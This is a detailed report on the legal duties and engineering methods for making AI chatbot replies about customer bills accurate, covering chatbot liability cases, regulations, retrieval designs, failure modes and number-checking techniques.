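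The clinic had to stop making the statements and pay €260 towards the cost of the association's warning letter. It faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable repeat. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final in June 2026, and the court had given permission to appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

DLA Piper (2026), in *The emerging common law of chatbots*, sees the Canadian and German cases as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. Two weeks after the Hamm judgment, another German court, LG München I (2026), held a search engine operator directly liable for false AI-generated overviews about businesses because they were the operator's own content. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate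 liability*, found no reported South African case on chatbot liability, but they expect courts there to reason much as the Canadian tribunal did.

### Duties to be accurate and clear

Regulators have mostly applied existing duties to AI. Under the CMA guidance, a firm is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. The firm must answer questions about prices, products and rights accurately, and can also mislead customers by leaving information out. Authorities can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law.

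Energy suppliers in Great Britain have a more specific duty. Their licence from the regulator, Ofgem, requires the information they give household customers to be complete, accurate and not misleading, whether in what it says or in what it leaves out. Under that standard, a letter telling Ms Lopez what to pay could be a breach if it left out her $35.00 instalment, even if every sentence in it was true.

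British banks, lenders and other financial firms must also follow the Consumer Duty, a set of rules from the Financial Conduct Authority. Its section on consumer understanding requires firms to communicate in a way that customers are likely to understand and that equips them to make timely, properly informed decisions. A faithful message can fail this test. For example, "Your liability comprises the current-period charge and an instalment in arrears" may match the record but leave a customer unsure what to pay.

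Data protection law covers the record itself. Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and the UK's version of it, require companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase wrong data without delay. The meter reading behind Ms Lopez's bill is personal data, so these duties apply to a mistyped reading. If the company also saves the faulty reply without marking it as wrong, software may later retrieve "nothing overdue" as a source for the next reply.

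Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. The Act's much heavier duties apply to "high-risk" uses. The uses it lists include judging a person's creditworthiness but not explaining a bill, so an ordinary explanation is probably not high-risk. A system that also scored Ms Lopez's credit before offering her a payment plan could well be. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the heavier duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

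### When a question starts a formal dispute

In the United States, Regulation Z covers credit cards and similar accounts, and Regulation E covers electronic transfers. They matter more for what a company must do when a customer questions a charge than for how it words a message, and neither governs an electricity bill as such.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, part of Regulation Z. Under this section, a "billing error" includes a miscalculation on a statement, a payment that the lender failed to credit, and any charge on the statement for which the customer asks for clarification. A cardholder can therefore start the formal procedure without claiming that anything is wrong.

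The notice must be in writing and reach the lender within 60 days of the first statement with the alleged error. A lender can choose to accept electronic notices, and if it accepts them by chat, a question to its chatbot may count as one. The lender then has 30 days to acknowledge the notice, and two complete billing cycles, at most 90 days, to resolve it. A chatbot that explained the charge and closed the conversation could leave the lender in breach even if the explanation was right.

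Meanwhile, the cardholder can withhold the disputed amount, and the lender may not try to collect it or report it as delinquent. In the CFPB's example, a customer disputes $2 of a $300 bill and pays the other $298 on time. She keeps her interest-free period on the $298, even if the lender later finds no error. A message asking her to "pay the full $300 while we investigate" would therefore misstate her rights.

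Regulation E is stricter about how the procedure begins. The CFPB explains that a bank must start investigating promptly after a spoken complaint, without waiting for written confirmation, so a phone conversation with an AI agent may be enough. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* lists requests for information among the "errors" that trigger the procedure, including requests to find out whether an error occurred. But the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors* excludes a customer who only wants to know whether a payment went through and doesn't assert an error. A system that answers these messages therefore has to distinguish a customer checking whether a payment went through from one asking why it was taken twice.

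The CFPB also published a research report on chatbots in consumer finance in 2023, which warned that wrong answers could harm customers and break the law but created no new duties. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, although the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. The withdrawals do not repeal Regulations Z and E, which are binding rules.

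### Reaching a person

California has passed a law on customer service chatbots that covers escalation but not accuracy. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), businesses with more than $500 million in yearly revenue may not present a chatbot as human. During business hours, they must also let customers ask for a person, and make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. The law starts on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

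*Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* (Office of Assemblymember Zbur, 2026) named utility accounts among the services customers struggle to get help with. The law exempts certain telephone and water services that comply with the state's service rules, but its exemptions don't mention electricity. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to email requests.

A company whose chatbot got every bill wrong could still comply with this law, as long as a person was available. That duty helps someone like Ms Lopez only if she suspects a mistake, and she has no reason to ask for a person if the chatbot tells her nothing is overdue. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers can't sue under it. The penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

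### Whether liability is enough

Companies arguably have enough reason already to avoid severe errors. They answer for what their chatbots tell customers, they can face large fines, and a case like *Moffatt* brings bad publicity that costs far more than the $812.02 awarded. A customer who loses a payment plan or a large sum also has good reason to find out why, and will often have the message as evidence.

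It is much less convincing for small errors. Suppose 10,000 messages each cause a customer to overpay by $5, and 1% of those customers notice and get their money back. In general, if *N* is the number of messages, *L* the loss from each and *d* the share of customers who recover it, then

harm to customers = N × L = $50,000

cost to the company = d × N × L = $500

A check at ten cents a message would cost $1,000 and could prevent $50,000 of harm, but a company that looked only at its refunds would not buy it. For the company's cost to equal the harm, each successful claim would have to cost it 1/*d* times the customer's loss, or 100 times in this case. Air Canada had to pay about 1.25 times Moffatt's loss. The numbers in the example are invented, but the gap between the company's cost and the harm exists whenever some customers don't notice the error or don't complain.

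Companies have their own reasons to fix some small errors. If a message understates what customers owe, the company collects less money on time and gets more phone calls. An error that makes customers overpay doesn't cause these problems, so it is likely to last longer.

Public enforcement can close part of the gap, because it doesn't depend on individual customers bringing claims. The German consumer association won without showing that any patient had lost money. But that case depended on public facts, and anyone could ask the clinic's chatbot the same three questions. An outsider can't log in as Ms Lopez and compare a reply with her payment-plan ledger. For errors about individual accounts, the company is usually the only party with both the message and the records, so probably no one else will check one against the other.

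## Fetching the right record for the right customer

A mistake in fetching tends to get past every later check. If Ms Lopez asks about September and the software fetches August's invoice, a reply that gives August's $91.98 as the amount due still matches the fetched invoice.

The usual ways to fetch customer data differ mainly in how much they leave to the model. A programmer can write a fixed query or give the model a set of approved functions to call. The model can also write its own database query, or software can turn the records into text and search for the passages most similar to the question.

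### Fixed queries and approved functions

A fixed query for Ms Lopez might look like this in SQL, the standard language for querying databases:

`SELECT total, due_date FROM invoices WHERE account = ? AND period = ?`

Software fills the two placeholders in a prewritten query with the verified account number and the month, without involving the model. The same request always runs the same query, and engineers can test it before launch. But someone has to anticipate the question. A query for the last two invoices is enough to answer "why did my bill go up?" but not "how much did I use last winter?"

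Letting the model choose from a set of functions is more flexible. It picks one that fits the question, such as `get_invoice(month)` or `get_payment_plan()`, and ordinary code runs the query. However, the model can choose the wrong function or the wrong month.

The language model shouldn't choose which customer's account to open. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) presents VAmoS Energy, a test in which voice agents take calls about utility bills. Its account functions run only after the caller has given a matching account number, name and third detail, such as a postal code. They then use the verified account and take no account number from the model, so a model that changes 4471 to 4417 can't open another customer's records. Approved functions can still return misleading results. In VAmoS Energy, the account balance function returns zero arrears even when a payment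 plan instalment is overdue.

In *Bypassing Document Ingestion*, Mansouri, Pilla and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, a set of functions for querying a commercial database of company accounts. It answered 69.7% of 990 financial questions correctly, and 73.8% of the 668 for which it had fetched clearly relevant data. More than half of its wrong answers therefore came after a successful fetch, though the same model also did the grading and may have marked some answers wrongly. Mansouri and colleagues also point out that a question can safely leave out the year when the system searches a single annual report. The question has to state the period when a function can reach every year, or all of Ms Lopez's bills.

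### Queries written by the model

A model that writes its own SQL can answer questions nobody foresaw. It works from the schema, the list of tables and columns, and has to infer what each one means.

*BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three private company databases, which are much messier than public ones. The current version of the benchmark has 9,128 questions, and its databases average about 100 tables and 870 columns each. An agent using Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy, 11.4%, and the same agent using GPT-5.2 got 10.8%. Hints that included the right tables and columns raised accuracy to only 30.1%. *NIFT-SQL* (November 2026) still reports 10.8% for GPT-5.2 on the benchmark. Today's leading models are much more capable than these two models and would probably do better.

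Ms Lopez's question is also far simpler than most of these, some of which need more than 100 lines of SQL. Chen and colleagues included some structurally simple questions that required knowledge of the company's own codes and terms. The same agent averaged 32.0% on these across seven models, compared with 7.2% on complex questions that needed no such knowledge. So even when the SQL was simple, the models usually misinterpreted the company's codes and terms.

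Scores on public benchmarks are much higher. The top system on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* leaderboard scores 90.31 on one version of the test. That score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found an error rate of 62.8% in that version's annotations. XLANG Lab has also published the expected answers, so developers could tune their systems to them.

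Companies can give the model definitions of their business terms. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) asked three models 100 questions about a retail database. The models got 45.5% to 50.5% right with the schema alone, and 67.7% to 68.7% with a short document defining the business terms. Even in this study, by employees of a company that sells software for managing such definitions (Cube), almost a third of the answers were still wrong.

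They also cite a test by dbt Labs, another vendor, in which GPT-5.3-Codex scored 84.1% writing its own SQL and 100% using predefined measures, which work much like a list of approved functions. When models failed with the predefined measures, they typically refused to answer, whereas failures with their own SQL produced wrong numbers, stated confidently. A refusal is far better for a bill, because the customer can then ask a person.

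A model-written query can also return another customer's data. Pillai (2026), in *GROUND*, had Claude Opus 4.8 answer 100 questions about an invented chain of car dealers, where each user was allowed to see only certain dealers. When the model was given only the database schema, its queries broke the access rules on 78% of questions. Adding definitions of the business measures reduced this to 35%. The rate was zero with Pillai's own system, GROUND, which gives the model the user's access rule and uses code to reject any query that lacks the right filter. On real vehicle-safety data, the three rates were 33%, 33% and zero.

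Pillai concludes that access rules need enforcement, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of enforcing a rule from the effect of stating it, because the other systems never received the rule. With GROUND, only 9 of the 82 questions that called for a query needed any revision, so most of GROUND's advantage probably came from telling the model the rule. The check in code is still worth having because each remaining case could expose another customer's bill. Many databases can also apply such a filter to every query themselves.

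A query with a correct filter can still return the wrong answer. On a harder set of questions, a weaker model, Llama-3.3-70B, broke no access rules under GROUND but got only 25% of the results right. Model-written queries make more sense for a company's own analysts, who can read the SQL and notice an odd result. Customers' questions about bills are repetitive enough that fixed queries and approved functions can cover nearly all of them.

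### Why similar bills confuse a similarity search

Similarity search works much like the Wikipedia retriever of Lewis and colleagues. An embedding model produces the list of numbers for each text, called its embedding, and software ranks texts by how closely their embeddings point in the same direction as the question's:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here *q* is the embedding of the question and *d* is the embedding of a stored text. The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.

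This suits policy documents. A customer who asks "Can I pay a bit later?" needs the section on payment arrangements, even if it contains none of those words. Embeddings are good at matching meaning across different wording, and the section on payment arrangements is quite different from the one on moving house.

Bills are nearly the opposite. Turned into text, two of Ms Lopez's records might read "Account 4471, August 2026, 540 kWh, total $91.98" and "Account 4471, September 2026, 612 kWh, total $108.99". The wording is the same, and the information that matters is in the month and the numbers.

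Embeddings represent digits poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave Alice a 20% stake and the other gave her 5%. On average, the right answer scored higher 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With four-digit whole numbers, the average was 50.0%. These figures aren't an error rate for retrieving bills, because judging whether 20 is more than 15 is harder than matching a word such as "September".

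Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested retrieval on a collection of almost identical facts about drugs, a problem closer to billing. Similarity search ranked the right fact first only 20% of the time, no better than picking at random from similar facts. Looking up facts by an exact key, such as the drug and its target, found the right one every time.

Including the account number in an embedding search doesn't ensure that it returns the right customer's record. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) reports that exact identifiers and codes give embedding search no useful signal. *Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution* (2026) reports that records of different people can score as very similar because they share a name or a location. A search for "Lopez, account 4471" might well return another Lopez on the same street.

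An exact filter on account and month solves this problem, but it leaves only one invoice, so the similarity search has nothing to rank.

The search seems to be weaker here than the model that reads its results. Zahn and Chana also put up to 7,000 facts directly into Claude Sonnet 4.5's input, and it found the right one every time, even among 1,000 deliberately confusable ones. A company could therefore fetch several of Ms Lopez's invoices by account number and use the model to pick out the right one. But the binding errors in NumTrace are a good reason to fetch only the months needed to answer the question.

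### The Manulife call centre

The insurer Manulife and its American arm, John Hancock, built a system for call-centre staff that uses similarity search on customer records (Murtaza, Nie and colleagues, 2025, *Implementing Retrieval Augmented Generation Technique on Unstructured and Structured Data Sources*). The system uses similarity search instead of model-written queries because those need extra model calls and are sometimes wrong.

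The customers' policy details filled 50 million database rows, which the team merged into three tables with a total of 4.5 million rows. Software turned each row into a piece of text with the column heading next to each value, as in "Benefit Amount: 123.45". It stored each piece's policy number separately so that a search could be limited to one policy. A second index held general policy documents and staff notes, cut into pieces of 400 tokens. A nightly job replaced the rows that had changed.

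An employee had to enter a policy number or related information to get an answer about a customer. The software spelled out abbreviations in the question and fetched the two to four closest pieces from the indexes. GPT-3.5 then wrote an answer with source numbers, and GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5 how well the fetched material supported it.

Over 26 weeks in 2024, staff asked 27,471 questions and rated 1,302 of the answers, about 5%. Of the rated answers, 52.07% received five stars for accuracy and 53.69% for completeness. The average response time fell from 21.91 to 7.33 seconds, mainly because engineers stopped the search from returning embeddings along with the text.

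Murtaza and colleagues write that the system consistently gave accurate answers without hallucinations, apart from occasional errors due to missing data or ambiguous context. The ratings don't support so strong a claim, because almost half were below five stars, staff chose which answers to rate, and a four-star answer may have been wrong or just awkward.

The ratings from weeks 12 to 14 are more informative. Employees' ratings fell because they were asking about a policy that was missing from the index, and the system could draw an ambiguous answer from another source. Their ratings recovered once engineers added the missing data. GPT-4's weekly average rating stayed above 4 the whole time. It could compare an answer only with the material the search had fetched, so it couldn't detect that the right record was missing. The employees knew the products well enough to notice, but a customer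 reading the same answer in an email probably wouldn't.

Murtaza and colleagues also recommend preparing counts and sums in advance. A search that returns only two to four rows may miss some of what a customer owes, so it can't reliably answer "What do I owe altogether?"

### Retrieval failures, step by step

Whatever the method, a fetch can go wrong in at least seven ways.

| Failure | What could happen to Ms Lopez | Sign in the log | Guard |
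|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong customer or account | A reply about her home uses the workshop's $64.30 | The record's account number differs from the one she asked about | An access filter that code adds to every query, plus an exact match on the account |
| Wrong billing period | August's invoice stands in for September's | The record's period differs from the period requested | An explicit month in every request |
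| Stale copy | She pays the $35.00 at noon, and an afternoon reply still calls it overdue | The copy is older than the last change to the account | A snapshot time on every record, with a maximum age |
| Superseded tariff or policy | The explanation of September's bill uses the old price of $0.14 | The tariff's dates don't cover September | Effective dates on every version |
| Missing second ledger | The reply leaves out the instalment | No query to the payment-plan ledger | A required-field list |
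| Truncated table | A function returns the first ten of 24 invoices, and September's isn't among them | Fewer rows returned than the database counted | A row count, and an error if the numbers differ |
| Headings lost | The model receives "612 0.15 91.80" | Values with no field names in the model's input | A field name, unit and period next to each value |

Engineers can find these signs only if the log includes the account, period, version and time of every fetched record, as well as the exact text the model received.

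Systems often retrieve records for the wrong period because the question is vague. In Pillai's test, three questions left out the year. The expected answers were for 2025, but GROUND answered for the current year to date, which was a reasonable reading. When Ms Lopez asks about her "last bill", she may mean the latest one or the last one she paid. Code should turn the phrase into a specific month before the query runs, and the reply should name that month so she can spot a misunderstanding.

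For tariffs, "always use the latest version" is the wrong rule. If she disputes September's bill in December, the software needs the tariff that applied in September, even if the company has since replaced it. The right version is the one for which

start date ≤ date of use < end date

Similarity search can find the right policy document, but it is a poor way to choose between versions, since an old tariff and its replacement may differ by a single digit. The system has to use dates to select which version the model receives.

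Software that searches an index instead of the live database is likely to retrieve stale copies of records. If the index updates once a night, a payment made at a random time will be missing from it for 12 hours on average. Fetching live data avoids most of this, but the records should also all date from the same moment. Otherwise a reply could combine an invoice from before a payment with a balance from after it. Meyer and colleagues freeze every account in VAmoS Energy at the same point in time to keep due dates and arrears consistent, and a billing system can similarly use a single point in time for each reply.

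Software often loses headings when it extracts tables from documents such as PDFs, because the layout is hard to parse. Manulife's format avoids this by repeating the heading beside each value. But the example row in Murtaza and colleagues' paper has no currency, and Kasner and Dušek found that models guess a unit when the data doesn't include one. A field name such as `price_usd_per_kwh` makes a model much less likely to turn $0.15 into 0.15 cents.

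The missing ledger is the hardest failure to find because the log contains no bad record to examine. An engineer has to look for a query that should have run but didn't.

### When the model doesn't have enough to answer

It would help if models abstained, or declined to answer, whenever a record was missing, but they do so inconsistently. *Sufficient Context* (2024) separated questions by whether the retrieved material was enough to answer them, and found that when it wasn't, models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that leading models still had difficulty with questions that lacked necessary information. Some recognised in their reasoning that something was missing but still gave a definite answer.

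A clear instruction can greatly reduce unsupported claims. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models three-part questions with material that often covered only one or two of the parts. Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding one sentence that told them to answer only from the material, and to say when it didn't cover a part, cut these rates to 0% and 6%. With it, Llama also failed to answer 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

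This pilot had only 30 cases, all by one author, and some errors remained. The models tended to overstate the material, for example by turning "most programmes require 6.5" into "the score needed is 6.5". A billing equivalent would be turning "most late instalments incur no fee" into "you won't be charged a fee".

The same instruction may work less well when the system fetches the wrong record instead of none. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on passages in which a plausible wrong answer had replaced the right one. According to Mohammadi's summary, telling a model to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. An August invoice is easier to recognise as wrong than those passages were, because the month is printed on it. Even so, code can compare that month with the one requested and reject the invoice if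 they differ, before the model reads it.

None of this would have recovered Ms Lopez's instalment. In Mohammadi's test, the question named every part that needed an answer. Neither Ms Lopez's question nor her invoices mention a payment plan, so even a model that abstains perfectly would answer $108.99. Mohammadi also accepted replies that said nothing about an uncovered part. That is reasonable in a test of unsupported claims, but it would let a reply omit an overdue sum.

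### Field recall

Once the company has listed the fields that each type of question requires, ordinary code can check for them before the model writes anything. The measure is

field recall = required fields fetched / required fields

Ms Lopez asked why her bill went up and what she has to pay. That requires eight fields:

- electricity used in August and in September
- the price per kWh in each month
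- the total for each month
- September's due date
- any overdue instalment on her payment plan

Tax and the fixed charge don't need their own fields here, since software can calculate them from these figures and the 5% tax rate. The software queried the invoices but not the payment-plan ledger, so it fetched seven of the eight fields and missed the overdue $35.00. Field recall was 7/8, or 87.5%.

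A field should count as fetched only if it comes from the right account, period and version. Otherwise the software could retrieve August's total instead of September's and still get a perfect score. If the software queries the ledger and finds nothing overdue, it has fetched the field, and the value is "none". If the query fails or never runs, the field is missing. The software should store these two results differently, because a model can easily treat a blank as zero.

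Average field recall can hide how many requests are missing a field. If each request requires *n* fields, and a share *q* of requests lack exactly one while the rest lack none, the average is 1 − *q*/*n*. With eight fields, an average of 98.75% could mean that one request in ten is missing a field. The measure also weights all fields equally, so a missing August price and a missing overdue instalment both give 87.5%, although the second could lead to Ms Lopez losing her payment plan.

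It is safer to block the model from writing a normal reply until every required field on the list is there. If the ledger is down, the software can try again, pass the question to an employee, or send the part of the reply it can support with a plain statement such as "I can't see your payment plan at the moment".

The gate can detect a missing field only if that field is on the list of required fields. If nobody had included the instalment, the software would have fetched seven of seven fields and scored 100%, and Ms Lopez would have received the same incomplete reply. To find such gaps, the company can list every system that can hold a debt or a deadline for a customer, and check that each one either supplies a required field or has a documented reason not to.

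## Writing the message so that its figures come from the record

A model can write August's total in a sentence about September even when its input contains all eight fields. The possible errors depend on how much of the message the model writes, which can range from none of it to every word and digit.

The six designs below run from least freedom to most. Each has to tell Ms Lopez what she owes for September.

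| Design | How it states the amount | Errors it rules out | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | "Your September bill is $108.99, due on 21 October." People wrote the words, and code filled in the month, amount and date. | Anything a model might add or change | Mistakes in the template, including facts its author left out |
| Approved sentences | The same sentence, which a model picked from a list | Invented and miscopied values, and badly worded policies | A sentence that doesn't apply to her, or a missing one |
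| Placeholders | "You have `{{sep_total}}` to pay by `{{sep_due_date}}`." | Invented and miscopied values, if software rejects any digits the model types itself | The wrong field, false words around the right field, unsupported causes, misstated policies, omissions |
| Restricted decoding | "You have $108.99 to pay by 21 October." The model could write only numbers from its input. | Numbers that appear nowhere in the input | The same as for placeholders |
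| Free prose with citations | "You have $108.99 to pay by 21 October (September invoice)." | None, though errors are easier to find | All eight types |
| Free prose with an instruction to stick to the record | "You have $108.99 to pay by 21 October." | None, though some become rarer | All eight types |

When nothing goes wrong, Ms Lopez gets nearly the same sentence from all six, so a demonstration won't show much about which is safer. None of them can correct a mistake in the record.

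### Templates and approved sentences

A template can still contain a binding error. If a programmer links the "total" slot to the energy charge, Ms Lopez's letter will give $91.80 as the amount due, and every other customer's letter will be wrong in the same way. But testing the template on one known account would reveal the mistake, and correcting the link would fix it for everyone.

The bigger difficulty is the number of templates. An explanation of a bill depends on whether use and price each rose, fell or stayed the same, and on whether anything is overdue. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 letters. If software assembles the letters from single sentences, people need to approve only 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 sentences. Also saying whether the customer has another account would double the number of letters to 36 but add only two sentences, for a total of 10.

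Ordinary code can choose most of these sentences, because the account data determines which ones apply. A model is more useful for working out what the customer is asking. If the model also chooses the answer, it might wrongly pick "You have nothing overdue" for Ms Lopez, even though a lawyer approved the wording. Each sentence therefore needs a condition in code. "You have nothing overdue" should be available only when the query to the payment-plan ledger has returned "none".

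### Placeholders

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, had a model write its own template for each case. In their method, SymGen, software first gives the model the data as named fields with values. The model then writes ordinary text, but puts a field's name in double braces wherever a value belongs:

> Your September bill is `{{sep_total}}`, due on `{{sep_due_date}}`.

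A short program called a parser reads this notation and replaces each name with its stored value. The model never generates the digits of $108.99, so it can't miscopy them.

To test whether the models chose the right fields, three of the authors checked the references in 20 basketball reports. GPT-3.5 was right 99.8% of the time and GPT-4 99.5%. A simple program instead searched finished reports for each value in the data and linked every match to that field. It was right only 35% to 46% of the time, probably because the same small numbers occur all over a basketball table. Ms Lopez's $12.00 fixed charge is also on both invoices, so the model has to name the field as it writes, because a later search for "12.00" can't show which month's charge a sentence refers to.

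If each reference is 99.5% accurate and errors are independent, a message with ten references has about a 5% chance of containing at least one wrong field (1 − 0.995¹⁰). The 99.5% figure comes from 2023 models, and current ones should do better.

The references also let readers, such as staff reviewing a draft, see where each number came from. In a study with 60 people, half of the reports displayed the source field when the reader pointed at a number. People checked these reports 20% faster and felt slightly more confident, but they were no better at spotting errors.

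When a reference pointed to a field that didn't exist, or the model got the notation wrong, the parser printed "undefined". This happened in up to 4% of outputs, depending on the model and task. A billing system should hold back any message that contains this error.

A correct field can also sit in a false sentence:

- "You have already paid `{{sep_total}}`."
- "Your bill fell by `{{bill_change}}`."
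- "All you owe us is `{{sep_total}}`."

In each case the software would fill in the right number, but Ms Lopez would read something untrue. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the text around a reference may be wrong. The sentence about the bill falling is especially risky if the company hides the values from the model for privacy, because the model then can't tell whether the bill rose or fell. Code can solve this by supplying the direction in a separate field, with the value "higher" or "lower".

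Placeholders are still in use. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) includes a prompt for writing artificial German hospital letters. The model must use placeholders from a fixed catalogue instead of real names, dates or numbers. Each reference to a person also specifies the grammatical case, so that the software can insert the right form. English bills need much less of this, but a system still has to choose between singular and plural to avoid errors such as "1 instalments".

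*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) adds a check when the text is displayed. The model writes each number with the identifier of a stored fact, which has a value, a unit, a time and the person or thing it describes. The software that displays the text compares the number with that fact and marks it as verified only if they match. A company can require an exact match or allow rounding. If it allows rounding to the nearest dollar, "$109" would match a stored value of $108.99, which is fine in a summary of spending but not in a request for payment.

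Numbers that fail the check, or have no identifier, can still appear without the mark. That suits an economist reading statistics, but a customer may well pay an unmarked amount, so a billing system should block unmarked amounts. The comparison also covers only the number and its unit. "In August you used 612 kWh" would pass even if the model had linked 612 to September's usage. Solatorio says the guarantee applies only to numbers, not to reasoning or other facts.

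### Restricting what the model can write

Constrained decoding works inside the model's word-by-word prediction. At each step the model assigns a probability *p* to every possible next token. The software sets the forbidden tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one again:

q(t) = p(t) / α, where α = Σ p(t) over the allowed tokens

Suppose Ms Lopez asks what she must pay to bring her home account up to date. The answer is $143.99, a derived value that appears in no record. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each amount is one token and that the model gives $143.99 a probability of 0.65, September's $108.99 a probability of 0.20, August's $91.98 a probability of 0.10, and other amounts outside the record the remaining 0.05. The amounts in the record then have a total probability α of 0.30. If the software allows only those amounts, the chance of $108.99 rises to 67% and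 that of $91.98 to 33%, so the model is always wrong instead of being right 65% of the time.

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) measure this distortion at each step as log(1/α), which is about 1.2 in the example. It is zero when the model already prefers allowed tokens, and it adds up over a long output. They tested six small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on competition mathematics problems. Describing a required output format in the prompt lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points. When software also enforced the format, accuracy was 10.6 to 30.6 points lower than with a plain prompt. The largest model's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 47.6%.

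Part of that loss may also arise because the model can't write out its reasoning before it answers. In the paper's worked example, the format allows only the final answer. The paper's remedy is to let the model draft freely, then have it produce the restricted version with the draft in view. This brought the largest model back up to 58.6%.

A bill explanation should be affected less, because the restriction applies only to the numbers. The restriction does harm mainly when the explanation needs a number that isn't on the list.

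The same technique can keep quotations exact. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built CHyD for fields such as aircraft maintenance, where paraphrasing a procedure can invalidate it. When the model opens a square bracket, the software allows only tokens that continue a passage in the supplied documents, until the model closes the bracket. With CHyD, between 98% and 100% of quotes were exact. When models wrote quotes freely, as few as 37% were exact for one model on medical questions. Most of CHyD's remaining failures seem to have occurred because models merged the opening bracket with the next letter, so the software didn't detect the start of the quote.

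Exact quotes were not always the right ones. Across four tests with Qwen3, the share of exact quotes rose from 87% to 100%, but the share matching the expected answer stayed at about 33%. The model still chooses what to quote and where to stop. If a company's terms read "No late fee applies if you pay within 14 days", a model could quote "No late fee applies" word for word and mislead customers who pay after 14 days. On long medical documents, the method also took over six seconds per answer, compared with about two for free quotation.

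In a bill, quoting makes most sense for payment terms and tariffs, where the company wants its own wording. Quoting only complete sentences would remove the risk of a quote that stops too early.

### A design for utility bills

Manjunath and Pruefer (2026), in *A Generative-AI Framework for Intelligent Utility Billing*, apply restricted decoding to electricity bills. For each customer, software assembles an input *J* with the electricity used, rates, taxes, the previous period's use and an estimate of carbon emissions. If *V(J)* is the set of numbers in that input, every number *t* in the generated statement must satisfy

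t ∈ V(J)

An auditing program then compares each number in the text with "the corresponding field" in the input and rejects the statement if any number differs.

The rule needs to apply to each complete figure, because language models usually write a number in several pieces. If the software only checked that each piece occurs somewhere in the input, it could accept "108" from September's total followed by ".98" from August's, and Ms Lopez would read $108.98, which is in neither invoice.

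Even with whole numbers, membership in the set is a weak test. The faulty reply to Ms Lopez from earlier makes this clear, if both of her invoices are in the input:

| Claim in the reply | True? | Does the set rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| You used 612 kWh in September | Yes | Yes |
| That is 72 kWh more than in August | Yes | No, because 72 is on neither invoice |
| Your bill is $17.01 higher | Yes | No, because $17.01 is on neither invoice |
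| The reason is that you used more electricity | No | Yes, because it contains no number |
| You owe $91.98 | No | Yes, because it is August's total |
| Payment is due by 21 October | Yes | Yes |
| You have nothing overdue | No | Yes, because it contains no number |

The rule forbids two true claims but allows all three false ones. If code calculates the 72 kWh and the $17.01 beforehand and adds them to the input, the whole reply passes, including its three errors.

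So the auditor has to catch binding errors, but Manjunath and Pruefer don't explain how it matches a number to a field. If it searches for the value, it will find $91.98 in August's invoice and approve it. If it infers from the sentence that the amount should be September's total, it will catch the mistake, but interpreting a sentence is much harder than matching digits.

A similar check failed this way in a working prototype. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that answers questions about American companies. Code computes every figure and stores it in a note, a small model, Mistral-7B, writes the answer, and a validator checks that every number appears in the notes. In November 2026 they asked how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter. The assistant was still reading a sample file about AMD, a rival chipmaker. It presented AMD's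 revenue as NVIDIA's and left out the margins. The validator accepted the answer on the first attempt because every number matched a note.

Manjunath and Pruefer's own results add little. They tested 30 statements for invented customers and report numerical hallucinations as "none observed" with restricted decoding and "non-zero" without it, but don't give the non-zero rate. A statement counted as wrong only if the auditor found a mismatch, so the test couldn't detect errors the auditor missed.

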